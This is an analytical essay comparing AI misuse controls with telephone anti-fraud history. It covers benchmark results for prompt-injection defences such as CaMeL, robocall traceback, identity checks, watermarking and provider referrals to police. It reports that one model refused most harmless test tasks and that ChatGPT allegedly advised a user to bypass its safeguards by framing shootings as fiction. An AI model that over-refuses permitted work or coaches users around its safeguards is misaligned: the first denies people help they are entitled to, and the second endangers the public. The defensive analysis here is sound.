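
*Trident* compares the two designs with an unprotected assistant on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks.

| Model and protection | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, none | 82.5% | 34.1% | $0.012 |
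| GPT-4.1, CaMeL | 42.3% | 0.0% | $0.034 |
| GPT-4.1, Trident | 68.0% | 0.1% | $0.119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 86.6% | 0.0% | $0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, CaMeL | 46.4% | 0.0% | $0.076 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Trident | 79.4% | 0.0% | $0.144 |

CaMeL stopped the attacks but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar test in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. Both tests come from teams proposing rival designs, so the results may understate how well CaMeL can perform. Trident completed many more tasks, but at up to ten times the cost of an unprotected assistant, and it asked for approval about once in every two attacked tasks. Trident's attack figures assume that the user approves every request.

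Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in this test without outside protection, because developers now train models to ignore planted instructions. *Trident* used harder tasks, in which the assistant has to act on what it reads. In those tasks, 12.9% of attacks on the unprotected Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. None succeeded with CaMeL, but it completed only 8.9% of the tasks. A perfect result on one test therefore doesn't show that training will stop attacks on another. CaMeL gives a firmer guarantee, but does so by attempting much less. As Willison reported, a group of researchers acknowledged that secure designs of this kind prevent an assistant from "solving arbitrary tasks", the ability that makes a general-purpose model useful.

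### Work on the successors in 2026

The loss in completed tasks may shrink as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that delegate work to other assistants, each protected by CaMeL. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. On a version of AgentDojo, it reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because one assistant passed untrusted text to another as if it were an instruction. The telephone network's separate signalling had a comparable weakness when one company accepted another's messages without checking them. When Peters-Gill and colleagues added a second channel for data between the assistants, no attack in their test succeeded.

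*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual comparison is unfair to these designs, because unprotected assistants in real products often ask a person to approve each important action, and a protected one can ask less often. The paper's design needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier one. For example, it can ask the user to vouch for an email containing ten tasks instead of approving each task. That saves time, but a user who vouches for an email without noticing a planted instruction allows the assistant to follow it.

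Assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally decide each step after seeing the result of the last. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write out in advance every branch it might need. The protected assistant kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but false information on the screen could still send it down the wrong branch. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, checked the whole plan against a set of rules before the assistant acted, to catch forbidden steps before the job began rather than halfway through.

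AT&T's new signalling stopped fraud and also improved the service. But CaMeL and its successors still make an assistant slower, more expensive to run or less capable, so companies have less reason to adopt them quickly.

### When the user is the criminal

All these designs assume that the user's own instructions are trustworthy. *Trident* states this assumption and does not consider attacks in the user's own request. If a swindler asks a CaMeL-protected assistant to write to 500 pensioners about a fake tax refund, the planning model may produce a working program to do it, and the software will protect that program from interference.

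The telephone redesigns had the same limit. Blue-box users sent commands that only the company's exchanges should have sent, and engineers could take away their ability to do so by introducing common-channel signalling. The new signalling did not stop a swindler who dialled a pensioner and paid for the call, because he was using the telephone as AT&T intended.

So separation can stop prompt injection roughly as common-channel signalling stopped the blue box, but it does little about a user who wants help with a crime. It also works without a provider's supervision. Someone who runs an open-weight model has good reason to install CaMeL, because it protects them from strangers, but no such reason to keep a feature that makes the model refuse their requests.

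### Training a model to refuse, or leaving knowledge out

Developers have two main ways to redesign the model itself against criminal use. One is refusal training, in which they show the model many example requests and reward it for declining harmful ones and for answering harmless ones that sound similar. The resulting behavior is part of the model, unlike a classifier that checks the conversation from outside.

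The reprogrammed phones at the bus terminal blocked a type of call regardless of the caller's purpose. A model trained to refuse has to classify each request from its wording, so refusal training has the same difficulty with fraud as classifiers do.

It can also block a lot of harmless work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo on safety grounds. It cannot have refused that many in every configuration, because it completed 69% of them without CaMeL. The team suspects that Fable 5 associated the test, which researchers built to study attacks, with misuse. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often it refuses ordinary users, but it shows that a safety feature can go badly wrong in an unfamiliar setting.

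Removing dangerous knowledge is closer to what the terminal did. Developers can leave certain documents out of the training data, such as detailed papers on making pathogens more contagious, or try to remove what a finished model learned from them. A model that never learned a procedure cannot reveal it, however the user words the request. Testers can check whether the removal worked by seeing whether the model's scores on the dangerous subject fall to the level of guessing (25% on four-choice questions) while its other scores stay the same. They should also test whether the model can work out the missing steps from related knowledge or find them by searching the web.

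This approach works only if criminals want a body of knowledge that most other people can do without, just as most people at the terminal could do without international calling. Some weapons research may qualify, but fraud and hacking do not. A swindler mainly needs a model that writes well, and a hacker needs many of the same skills as a programmer looking for mistakes in a company's own software. Even removing knowledge about pathogens would deprive vaccine researchers of useful information. A provider could keep a fuller version for them, but it would need a reliable way to find out who its customers are.

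## Identifying the caller and the AI user: robocalls, traceback and identity checks

Telephone companies once knew roughly who was calling, because each line ran to a known address. They lost much of that knowledge when calls moved to the internet, around the time computers made it cheap to call millions of strangers. A robocall is a call that plays a recorded or artificial voice, usually after a computer has dialled the number. Robocalls are the closest telephone precedent for AI misuse, because they let one person do work that had needed many people. American regulators have spent 35 years trying to stop illegal robocalls while leaving the telephone open to everyone.

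### Why the displayed number stopped being reliable

On the old network, the local exchange could identify which pair of wires a call came from, and a few companies carried it the rest of the way. An internet call can start from a computer anywhere in the world, and the caller's equipment can supply the number that the recipient sees. Honest callers use this too, such as a hospital that wants every doctor's call to show its main number. Showing a false number is called spoofing, and the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 prohibits it when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

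The price of calling also fell sharply. According to the *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, domestic long-distance calls cost 25 to 50 cents a minute fifty years ago, with each call rounded up to a full minute. Wholesale rates for calls to American mobile phones are now below one cent a minute, and some companies bill in units of six seconds. With six-second billing, if a million people answer a robocall and hang up within six seconds, the caller pays at most $1,000, compared with at least $250,000 at the old rates.

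Starting a telephone company became cheap as well. Some internet calling companies have only a few staff, rented servers and an online sign-up page. They earn very little on each call, so they have a reason to accept customers who make a large number of calls.

### The ban, the list and the signature

Congress responded first with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It prohibits most artificial or recorded voice calls to homes without the recipient's consent, and restricts the automatic dialling of mobile phones. Recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to three times as much if the violation was deliberate. This is a serious threat to an identifiable company with money, but recipients have to identify the caller before they can sue.

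The same law required the FCC to protect people who did not want sales calls. In 2003, the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission opened the national Do Not Call list, which telemarketers must check before dialling. The list works well against businesses that intend to obey the law, but scammers can ignore it, just as they can ignore an AI model's terms of service.

The TRACED Act of 2019 focused more on finding the caller. It let the FCC propose a fine for an illegal robocall without first issuing a warning, and gave the agency four years instead of one to act against intentional violations. It also led to rules requiring telephone companies to sign calls using a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how the system works.

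1. The caller's telephone company decides how much it knows about the caller. An A rating means that it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the displayed number. B means that it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. C means that it knows only where it received the call.
2. The company puts the displayed number, the rating and its own name into a short digital record and signs the record with a secret key.
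3. The record travels with the call, along with directions to a public key that anyone can use to check the signature.
4. The recipient's company checks it. If someone has changed the number on the way, the check fails. The company can use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

The signature proves which company vouched for the call, but not that the company was careful or honest. It also works only on internet-based networks, so a call that crosses older equipment usually arrives without one.

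### Following one call backwards

When the displayed number is false, investigators can still find the caller by traceback, following the call from carrier to carrier back to where it entered the network. Each carrier has a record of which carrier handed it the call, even if it knows nothing about the original caller. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of telephone companies that the FCC has designated for this work, coordinates the search.

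Suppose a retired teacher in Ohio receives a recorded voicemail from a caller posing as her bank. The displayed number belongs to a dentist in Iowa. She reports the voicemail through YouMail, a call-blocking app.

1. YouMail sends the recording and the details of the call to the Traceback Group. Its staff decide whether the call looks illegal and is worth tracing.
2. The group notifies the teacher's mobile company through a secure website. The company searches its records and finds that the call arrived from a long-distance carrier.
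3. The group asks the long-distance carrier, which finds that it received the call from a wholesaler.
4. The wholesaler names a small internet calling company.
5. That company finds that the call came from one of its own customers. It identifies the customer and reports whether it has warned them or closed the account.
6. The group can then send the case to the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department or a state attorney general.

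Tracing a call doesn't rely on the displayed number, but it does require every company that carried the call to keep records and answer investigators. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each company. Since January 2024, the FCC has required companies to reply within 24 hours, so a call that passed through five companies should take no more than about five days to trace.

The Industry Traceback Group (2025) reported 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024, averaging 4.9 hops each. In 69% of completed tracebacks, the originating company said it had warned the caller or cut them off, down from 84% in 2023. The group treats each traced call as a sample from a campaign that may include millions of others, so a few thousand tracebacks can cover a lot of calls.

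Callers and careless companies have adapted. Some impersonate a legitimate telephone company, even registering a similar web address. More companies now reply that they cannot find the call in their records, which stops the search. In about 7% of completed tracebacks, the company said someone had broken into its customer's account or equipment. During the year, 77 companies left at least three requests unanswered.

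### Cutting off the companies that let the calls in

The FCC can punish such companies by cutting them off. Every company that carries calls must file a plan for preventing illegal robocalls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and other companies may not accept calls directly from a company that isn't listed there. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies that had each appeared in at least one traceback, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others with deficient filings. In November 2026 it barred another eight for ignoring traceback requests and gave the rest of the industry two days to stop accepting their calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

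This is a much stronger form of disconnection than the one the police used against bookmakers, because removing one company can stop all the illegal callers it serves. But it can also cut off honest customers, and new companies keep appearing. *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary by TransNexus, which sells anti-robocall software, reports that tracebacks identified 30 or more new companies a month.

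According to the same summary, about half of tracebacks ended with a foreign company in 2020, but fewer than 10% did in 2025. If the change is real, American authorities can now reach far more of the companies responsible. But the companies reported their own locations, and some used stolen identities in their filings.

### How many illegal calls still get through?

The number of robocalls has barely changed. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that YouMail estimated 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, and that the annual total had stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. That is roughly 150 calls a year for every person in the United States. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports 4.35 billion in July 2026, the most in a year, although the total for the previous 12 months, 48.7 billion,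 was lower than in 2024 or 2025.

Many of these calls are legal, such as appointment reminders. YouMail classed 49% of the July calls as telemarketing or suspected scams. USTelecom, the industry association that leads the Traceback Group, argues in its *Illegal Robocalls Issue Brief* (2025) that scam robocalls have fallen more than 80% from their peak. The total could stay level while the worst calls declined, but USTelecom has an interest in showing that its members' efforts work. Some swindlers have also changed methods. The Traceback Group more than doubled its tracebacks of live scam calls in 2024, to 1,408, because it saw these calls doing more harm.

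Complaints to the FCC suggest a more modest improvement.

| Year | Recorded or automatically dialled calls, and junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | False caller numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 38,657 | 92,043 | 53,763 |
| 2021 | 46,189 | 97,677 | 57,075 |
| 2022 | 39,436 | 70,753 | 39,744 |
| 2023 | 31,042 | 57,917 | 31,594 |
| 2024 | 33,137 | 73,028 | 29,180 |

The FCC can count one complaint in several columns. Complaints about false numbers fell by 49% between 2021 and 2024, while those in the first column fell by 28%. Large telephone companies had to start signing internet calls in mid-2021, so one would expect this pattern if signatures discouraged spoofing. But most people who get a robocall never complain to the FCC, and many can't tell whether the number was false.

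Signing is still far from complete. In August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which uses data from the firm's customers. That was the highest share it had recorded, five years after the requirement began. The share was much higher for calls between the largest phone companies, at 84% in the first half of 2025, according to TNS (2025), another firm in the business.

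The ratings help somewhat in identifying robocalls. TransNexus identified 1.6% of A-rated calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of B-rated and 7.8% of C-rated calls. But the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. A company that profits from robocallers has an incentive to rate their calls highly, and the recipient's company cannot see the basis for the rating.

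The FCC has imposed large fines on illegal callers but collected very little of the money. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FCC had collected $6,790 of the $208 million in fines it had imposed on them since 2015. In 2024 neither the FCC nor the Justice Department collected anything for violations of the robocall law. The FCC can't sue for an unpaid fine itself and has to refer the case to the Justice Department. It had referred ten such cases since 2018, with fines totaling roughly $900 million. The threat of a fine does little to deter someone who has hidden the money or lives abroad.

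### The cloned president in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It encouraged Democrats not to vote in the primary. The displayed number belonged to a well-known Democratic organiser in the state who was not involved. An AI provider and the telephone system both responded within weeks.

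The AI provider acted first. Pindrop, a company that analyses voices for signs of fraud, concluded that the caller had probably used a tool from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Within a week of the calls, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible, but the voters had already heard the message.

Traceback led to Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls on the network, and to its customer Life Corporation, a Texas company that made automated calls. Lingo had given the calls an A rating although the displayed number did not belong to Life Corporation. New Hampshire's attorney general named both companies on 6 February. The same day, the FCC ordered Lingo to investigate and warned that other companies might have to stop accepting its calls.

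Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the campaign. He had paid Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, $150 to make the recording. The public learned of Kramer's role later in February, after Carpenter told NBC News about the job. Tracing the calls and the recording had led to Life Corporation and the user of the voice-cloning account, who were both working for Kramer, so investigators still needed witnesses and business records to connect him to the calls.

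In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller number. Kramer did not pay, and in December the FCC referred the fine to the Justice Department. New Hampshire also charged him with 11 felonies for voter suppression and 11 misdemeanours for impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls and said he had meant to warn people about AI. His defence also argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count.

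Lingo, by contrast, had a business to protect, and in August 2024 it settled for $1 million after the FCC proposed a $2 million fine. It also agreed to check its customers' legal names, addresses, registration numbers and lines of business against documents or other evidence. Pressure on the company therefore achieved more than the two attempts to punish the man who planned the calls, which had produced neither a conviction nor, by the end of 2024, a payment.

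The calls also led the FCC to confirm, in February 2024, that the 1991 law's limits on artificial voices cover cloned ones. But in October 2026 the FCC was considering a request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026).

### Asking customers who they are

Traceback identifies a customer account, which helps little if the customer opened it under a false name. The FCC already requires the company where a call starts to take "affirmative, effective measures" to know its customers, but lets each company choose the measures. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), adopted in April, proposes more specific know-your-customer checks, modelled partly on banks' checks against money laundering.

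Under the proposal, a company would have to collect a customer's name, physical address, government identification number and second telephone number before serving them. Customers who make many calls would also have to state what the service is for and which internet addresses they will call from. The company would verify the information and, according to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026), keep it for four years after the customer leaves. The FCC would calculate penalties per illegal call, so a company that ignored a million-call campaign could owe far more than one that missed a single call.

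Related rules cover access to telephone numbers. The FCC (2026) tightened the conditions for internet calling companies that get numbers directly, effective in March, then proposed extending the checks to companies that get numbers through others. In November it adopted further rules that require national security certifications (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*) and barred several Chinese telecom companies from direct access. Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*, writes that the ban aims to prevent scam robocalls and Chinese cyber espionage.

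The customer checks would also affect people who have never made a robocall. An American can currently buy a prepaid phone without showing identification, which matters to someone hiding from a violent partner or talking to a journalist. Bode (2026), in *16 Groups Warn FCC’s New ‘Robocall Plan’ Is Really About Dramatically Undermining Privacy*, reports that civil rights and privacy groups oppose the plan, and argues that it would help government surveillance more than it would stop robocalls. The FCC's questions show that it does not yet know how often criminals use prepaid phones for illegal calls.

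### What compulsory SIM registration achieved

More than 150 governments require people to register their identity when they buy a SIM card, the chip that connects a mobile phone to a network. They usually justify the requirement as a way to prevent terrorism, kidnapping or fraud.

There is little evidence that mandatory SIM registration reduces crime. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, reviewed the policy in 2013 and again in 2016 and found no empirical link to lower crime. Its members have to pay for registration, so it has an interest in the result, but governments that favour registration have not produced strong studies showing the opposite. Countries often introduce registration during a crime wave and change other policies at the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Registration could also help the police solve some crimes without preventing many.

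Mexico began registering mobile users in 2009, mainly to stop extortion and kidnapping by phone. It abandoned the register about three years later, after policymakers concluded that it had not helped to prevent or prosecute those crimes. Criminals could use stolen phones or register under someone else's name. The government made registration compulsory again in 2026.

The Philippines passed a SIM registration law in 2022, but scam messages continued after the registration deadline. Investigators told a Senate hearing in 2023 that they had registered a SIM card using a picture of a monkey. The checks were weak, so we can't infer from this case what a well-run system would achieve.

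Even under a better system, criminals could still buy the use of other people's identities. They can pay a poor person to register a SIM card, or buy registered cards in bulk and put them in a SIM box, a device that holds many cards and makes calls or sends texts through all of them. The Traceback Group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes in 2024. Compulsory registration makes it more expensive to stay anonymous, which may deter a casual prankster, but the added cost is probably minor for an organised gang.

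### Which AI users have to prove who they are

Most people can use a chatbot after giving an email address, and some providers also send a code to a mobile phone. The code shows that the user can receive messages at that number, but not who they are, so an AI provider that relies on it is subject to the weaknesses of telephone registration.

Some providers require more proof of identity when the risk is higher. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a person's government identity document before using some advanced models through its programming interface. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder to open hundreds of accounts. OpenAI said that a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. It also introduced age checks for ChatGPT, and adults whom its software mistakes for minors can submit a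 selfie or identity document. Age checks serve a different purpose and do not show whether a user is a swindler.

Governments have concentrated on the cloud companies that rent out computers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing the rule. Such checks could also cover some people who run downloaded models on rented machines.

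Identity checks suit large training jobs. Training a leading model requires renting thousands of chips for weeks and spending millions of dollars. Few customers do this, the cloud company negotiates with them directly, and even a very thorough check costs little compared with the contract. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) contrasts these jobs with requests to a finished model, which arrive in huge numbers, are often very small and frequently come from software. If a check costs the provider $2 and the customer spends 50 cents, the provider will either lose money on that customer or turn them away.

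A user can also split requests among many accounts. Someone who wants 10,000 phishing emails can use 100 accounts to request 100 each, whereas it is much harder to spread one enormous training job among customers who appear unrelated. A well-funded organisation can use thousands of accounts, as in the networks that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. A rule that applied only to heavy users might therefore miss the heaviest ones unless the provider could link their accounts.

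The FCC's proposal to ask more of high-volume callers makes sense because robocalls do little harm unless there are many of them. Volume is also a good sign of AI misuse for spam, but it is a poor sign that someone is seeking the most dangerous knowledge, since a person who wants instructions for a nerve agent may need only a few answers. Checks based on the type of request would work better in that case. A provider could let anyone ask for help with an essay, but require a verified identity and an institutional affiliation from anyone asking how to handle a dangerous virus.

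AI users are also harder to identify when their requests pass through other companies. A student may use a homework app that sends requests through a reseller, which has an account with the model's provider. The provider knows the reseller, but possibly only the app knows the student. This chain is very similar to the chain of telephone companies that carry a call, but it has no traceback group, and no general American rule requires each company in it to identify the previous one within 24 hours.

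Providers could build such a system without collecting every user's passport. OpenAI already asks businesses that use its models to label their requests with a stable code for each user, which lets it spot repeated abuse without learning users' names. Police with a legal order could trace the code to the business, which could identify the user. But a business that wanted to protect a lucrative spammer could give them a new code every day, just as some telephone companies give robocallers an A rating. Providers would have to test whether businesses were using the codes honestly and cut off the ones that cheated.

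Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of finished models and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. Those 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low to medium capabilities. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy more than monitoring training jobs. Linking every question to a legal name would intrude further, so providers should limit identity checks to uses where knowing the name justifies the loss of privacy.

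### Can a mark on the output replace the caller's number?

A phone call arrives with a number and leaves a record at each company that carries it. An AI-written email has no equivalent number or record linking it to the AI. The recipient can trace the account that sent it but may not know that a model wrote the text. A mark added to the output by the AI provider could give the recipient a place to start tracing the text back to the AI.

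One kind of mark is a signed label attached to a file that records which tool made it and when. Adobe, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others support a standard for this, called Content Credentials. It resembles STIR/SHAKEN in that anyone can check the signature to see whether the file has been altered. But the label does not carry over when someone takes a screenshot of an image or plays a recording over a telephone line.

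A watermark is harder to remove, because it is part of the content. In a method for text that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule divides the model's vocabulary into two lists before each word fragment, depending on the fragment that came before. The model slightly favours one list. A reader notices nothing, but someone who knows the rule can count how many fragments come from the favoured lists. With lists of equal size, the score is

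z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

where T is the number of fragments and g is the number from the favoured lists. Ordinary text should score close to zero. If 140 of 200 fragments are favoured, the score is (140 − 100) ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts. If 14 of 20 are favoured, the proportion is the same but the score is only 1.8, and about one ordinary text in 17 would do as well. A watermark can therefore identify a long essay much more reliably than a scam text message. Rewriting the text with another model also weakens or removes it.

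Even a perfect watermark usually identifies the model and not the user. A provider could vary the mark for each account, so that a recovered scam letter could be traced to the person who requested it. That would be much like a caller's number, but it would also let anyone with access to the detector find out who had used AI to write an anonymous complaint about an employer. A less intrusive method is to use a watermark that identifies only the provider, and let the provider search its stored conversations for the text if it receives a proper legal request. That works only while the provider keeps the conversations, and only if the scammer hasn't changed the words too much.

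Lawmakers have required marks on synthetic material mostly to help people recognise it, rather than to catch criminals. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to make their models' output detectable as artificial. A California law passed in 2024 goes a little further for images, video and sound by requiring large providers to embed their name, the time and a unique identifier. An investigator could give that identifier to the provider, which might be able to match it to an account.

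In the ElevenLabs case, analysts worked out which company's tool had probably made the voice, and the company found the account. A reliable watermark would have helped analysts identify the tool faster, provided it survived the telephone line. But Kramer could have asked for a voice made with an open-weight model, whose user can switch off the watermark or delete the code that adds it. Nearly half of telephone calls still arrive unsigned even though the law requires most companies to sign them, so a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud. A missing AI watermark would be even weaker evidence, because people also write emails and record their own voices without AI.

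## Who raises the alarm, and when a provider reports a user to the police

Tracing a robocall usually begins with a complaint from someone who received it. Police and telephone companies learned about most threatening calls the same way, because the victim was on the line. The victim of AI misuse usually takes no part in the conversation with the chatbot. A woman who receives a threatening letter can complain about it, but she cannot tell that a chatbot helped her former husband write it.

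### How complaints started telephone investigations

From the 1960s, Bell companies ran annoyance-call bureaus for customers who kept getting obscene, threatening or silent calls. If a new or unlisted number did not stop the calls, the customer could ask for a trap on their line.

1. The customer signed a form authorising the trap and wrote down the date and time of every unwanted call.
2. On older exchanges, the trap held the connection after the caller hung up, so that technicians could follow it back through the switches. On electronic exchanges, it recorded the calling number.
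3. The bureau compared the customer's notes with the trap's results to find the line responsible.
4. If the customer wanted to press charges, the company gave the caller's identity to the police. It normally did not tell the customer.

The customer's consent removed most of the privacy problem. A 1986 federal law requires a court order for most devices of this kind, but makes an exception when the user of the line consents. The company also did not need to listen to the calls, because the customer had heard them and could testify about them.

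Section 223 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1968, makes it a crime to call anonymously in order to threaten or harass someone, or to make a telephone ring repeatedly for that purpose. A caller can commit the crime without speaking, so the victim's testimony and a record of the calls may be enough to convict. The maximum sentence was originally six months in prison and is now two years.

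Telephone companies automated the trap from the late 1980s with a service called call trace. After an abusive call, the customer hung up and dialled a short code, and the exchange saved the caller's number for the police. New Jersey was one of the first states to get call trace and caller ID. In a 1990 study, the criminologist Ronald Clarke estimated that complaints about obscene and annoying calls in the state then fell by about a quarter. Fear of being identified probably deterred some callers, but some victims may also have stopped complaining because they could now see the caller's number.

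Complaints did not help the police detect telephone misuse when both people wanted the call. A bookmaker's customers did not report him, for example, so the police had to find him in other ways. Similarly, when someone uses a chatbot to plan a crime, nobody in the conversation has a reason to object, so if anyone raises the alarm before the crime, it will usually have to be the provider. A referral is a report about a user that a provider makes to the police on its own initiative.

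### When an American company may tell the police

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing the contents of those messages. Section 2702 of the federal criminal code lists the exceptions, including one for crimes and one for emergencies.

The Act's exception for crimes is much like the wiretap statute's and covers messages that a company obtained inadvertently. It is a poor fit for an AI provider that deliberately uses classifiers to detect murder plots.

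A company may also disclose messages to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. When Congress added this exception in 2001, the belief had to be reasonable and the danger immediate. Congress dropped both requirements a year later.

Both exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it, so the Act would not punish a company that knew of a planned murder and kept quiet. The police can also ask for data in an emergency, but only about a user they already know about. OpenAI received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. It received 28 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

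It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots, because Congress wrote it with email and similar services in mind. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message disclose it, and an AI provider can claim to be that recipient, just as it can claim to be a party to the conversation under wiretap law.

### The account that OpenAI closed

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report the user to the police.

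Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) wrote that the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral at the time.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI's software for recognising banned users who came back did not detect her. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed two members of her family at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

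O'Leary sent the letter on 26 February, two days after Canadian ministers had questioned the company. She said OpenAI had changed its threshold several months earlier. Reviewers could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it closed in June. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had rechecked the accounts it had closed under the old threshold. Doing so would have been an obvious precaution, and might have alerted the police to Van Rootselaar before the shooting.

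OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to act, and Canadian police can ask a court for permission to take guns from someone dangerous. But they would have had to judge a teenager's messages, and might have reached the same conclusion as OpenAI's reviewers.

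### The lawsuits

Survivors, victims' families, witnesses and the province are suing OpenAI in federal court in California. Eby blamed OpenAI for the 30 suits announced in early September, saying the company had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had tried to keep sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the judge let the parties withhold the passages about making weapons and explosives. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. This finding is narrower than a ruling that the Act does not apply, but other courts may take note of it.

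The plaintiffs' case is about ChatGPT's answers as well as OpenAI's silence. Corley described a user who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health, and noted the allegation that ChatGPT responded to requests for violent sexual fantasies. According to The Canadian Press, the magazine Mother Jones found that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

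On 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the company argued it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

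Those numbers suggest that the safeguards often worked, but a provider should also be able to notice a user whom its model has refused 1,800 times. How much the numbers show about the decision in June 2025 depends on how many of the refusals came before it.

The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision by California's highest court. A patient at a university clinic had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go because he seemed rational. About two months later he killed her. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger, which may include warning them.

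OpenAI has good reasons to resist the comparison, since a therapist has professional training and knows the patient, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users it has never met. But its trained reviewers had looked at this account and considered a referral, which brings the case closer to *Tarasoff* than if nobody at the company had read the conversations. A ruling based only on that review would give providers another legal reason not to look for danger.

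### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how a flagged conversation now reaches the police. Staff read the conversation and pass the case to investigators if they see signs of serious harm. The investigators assess the risk using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban, but an appeal cannot reverse a police visit that has already happened.

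On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI also did not say which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from.

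If 500 million people used ChatGPT in those three months, 200 referrals would be one for every 2.5 million users. That rate might mean that OpenAI is suitably cautious or that it is missing many dangerous people. A rise from one quarter to the next could likewise come from an increase in violent users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

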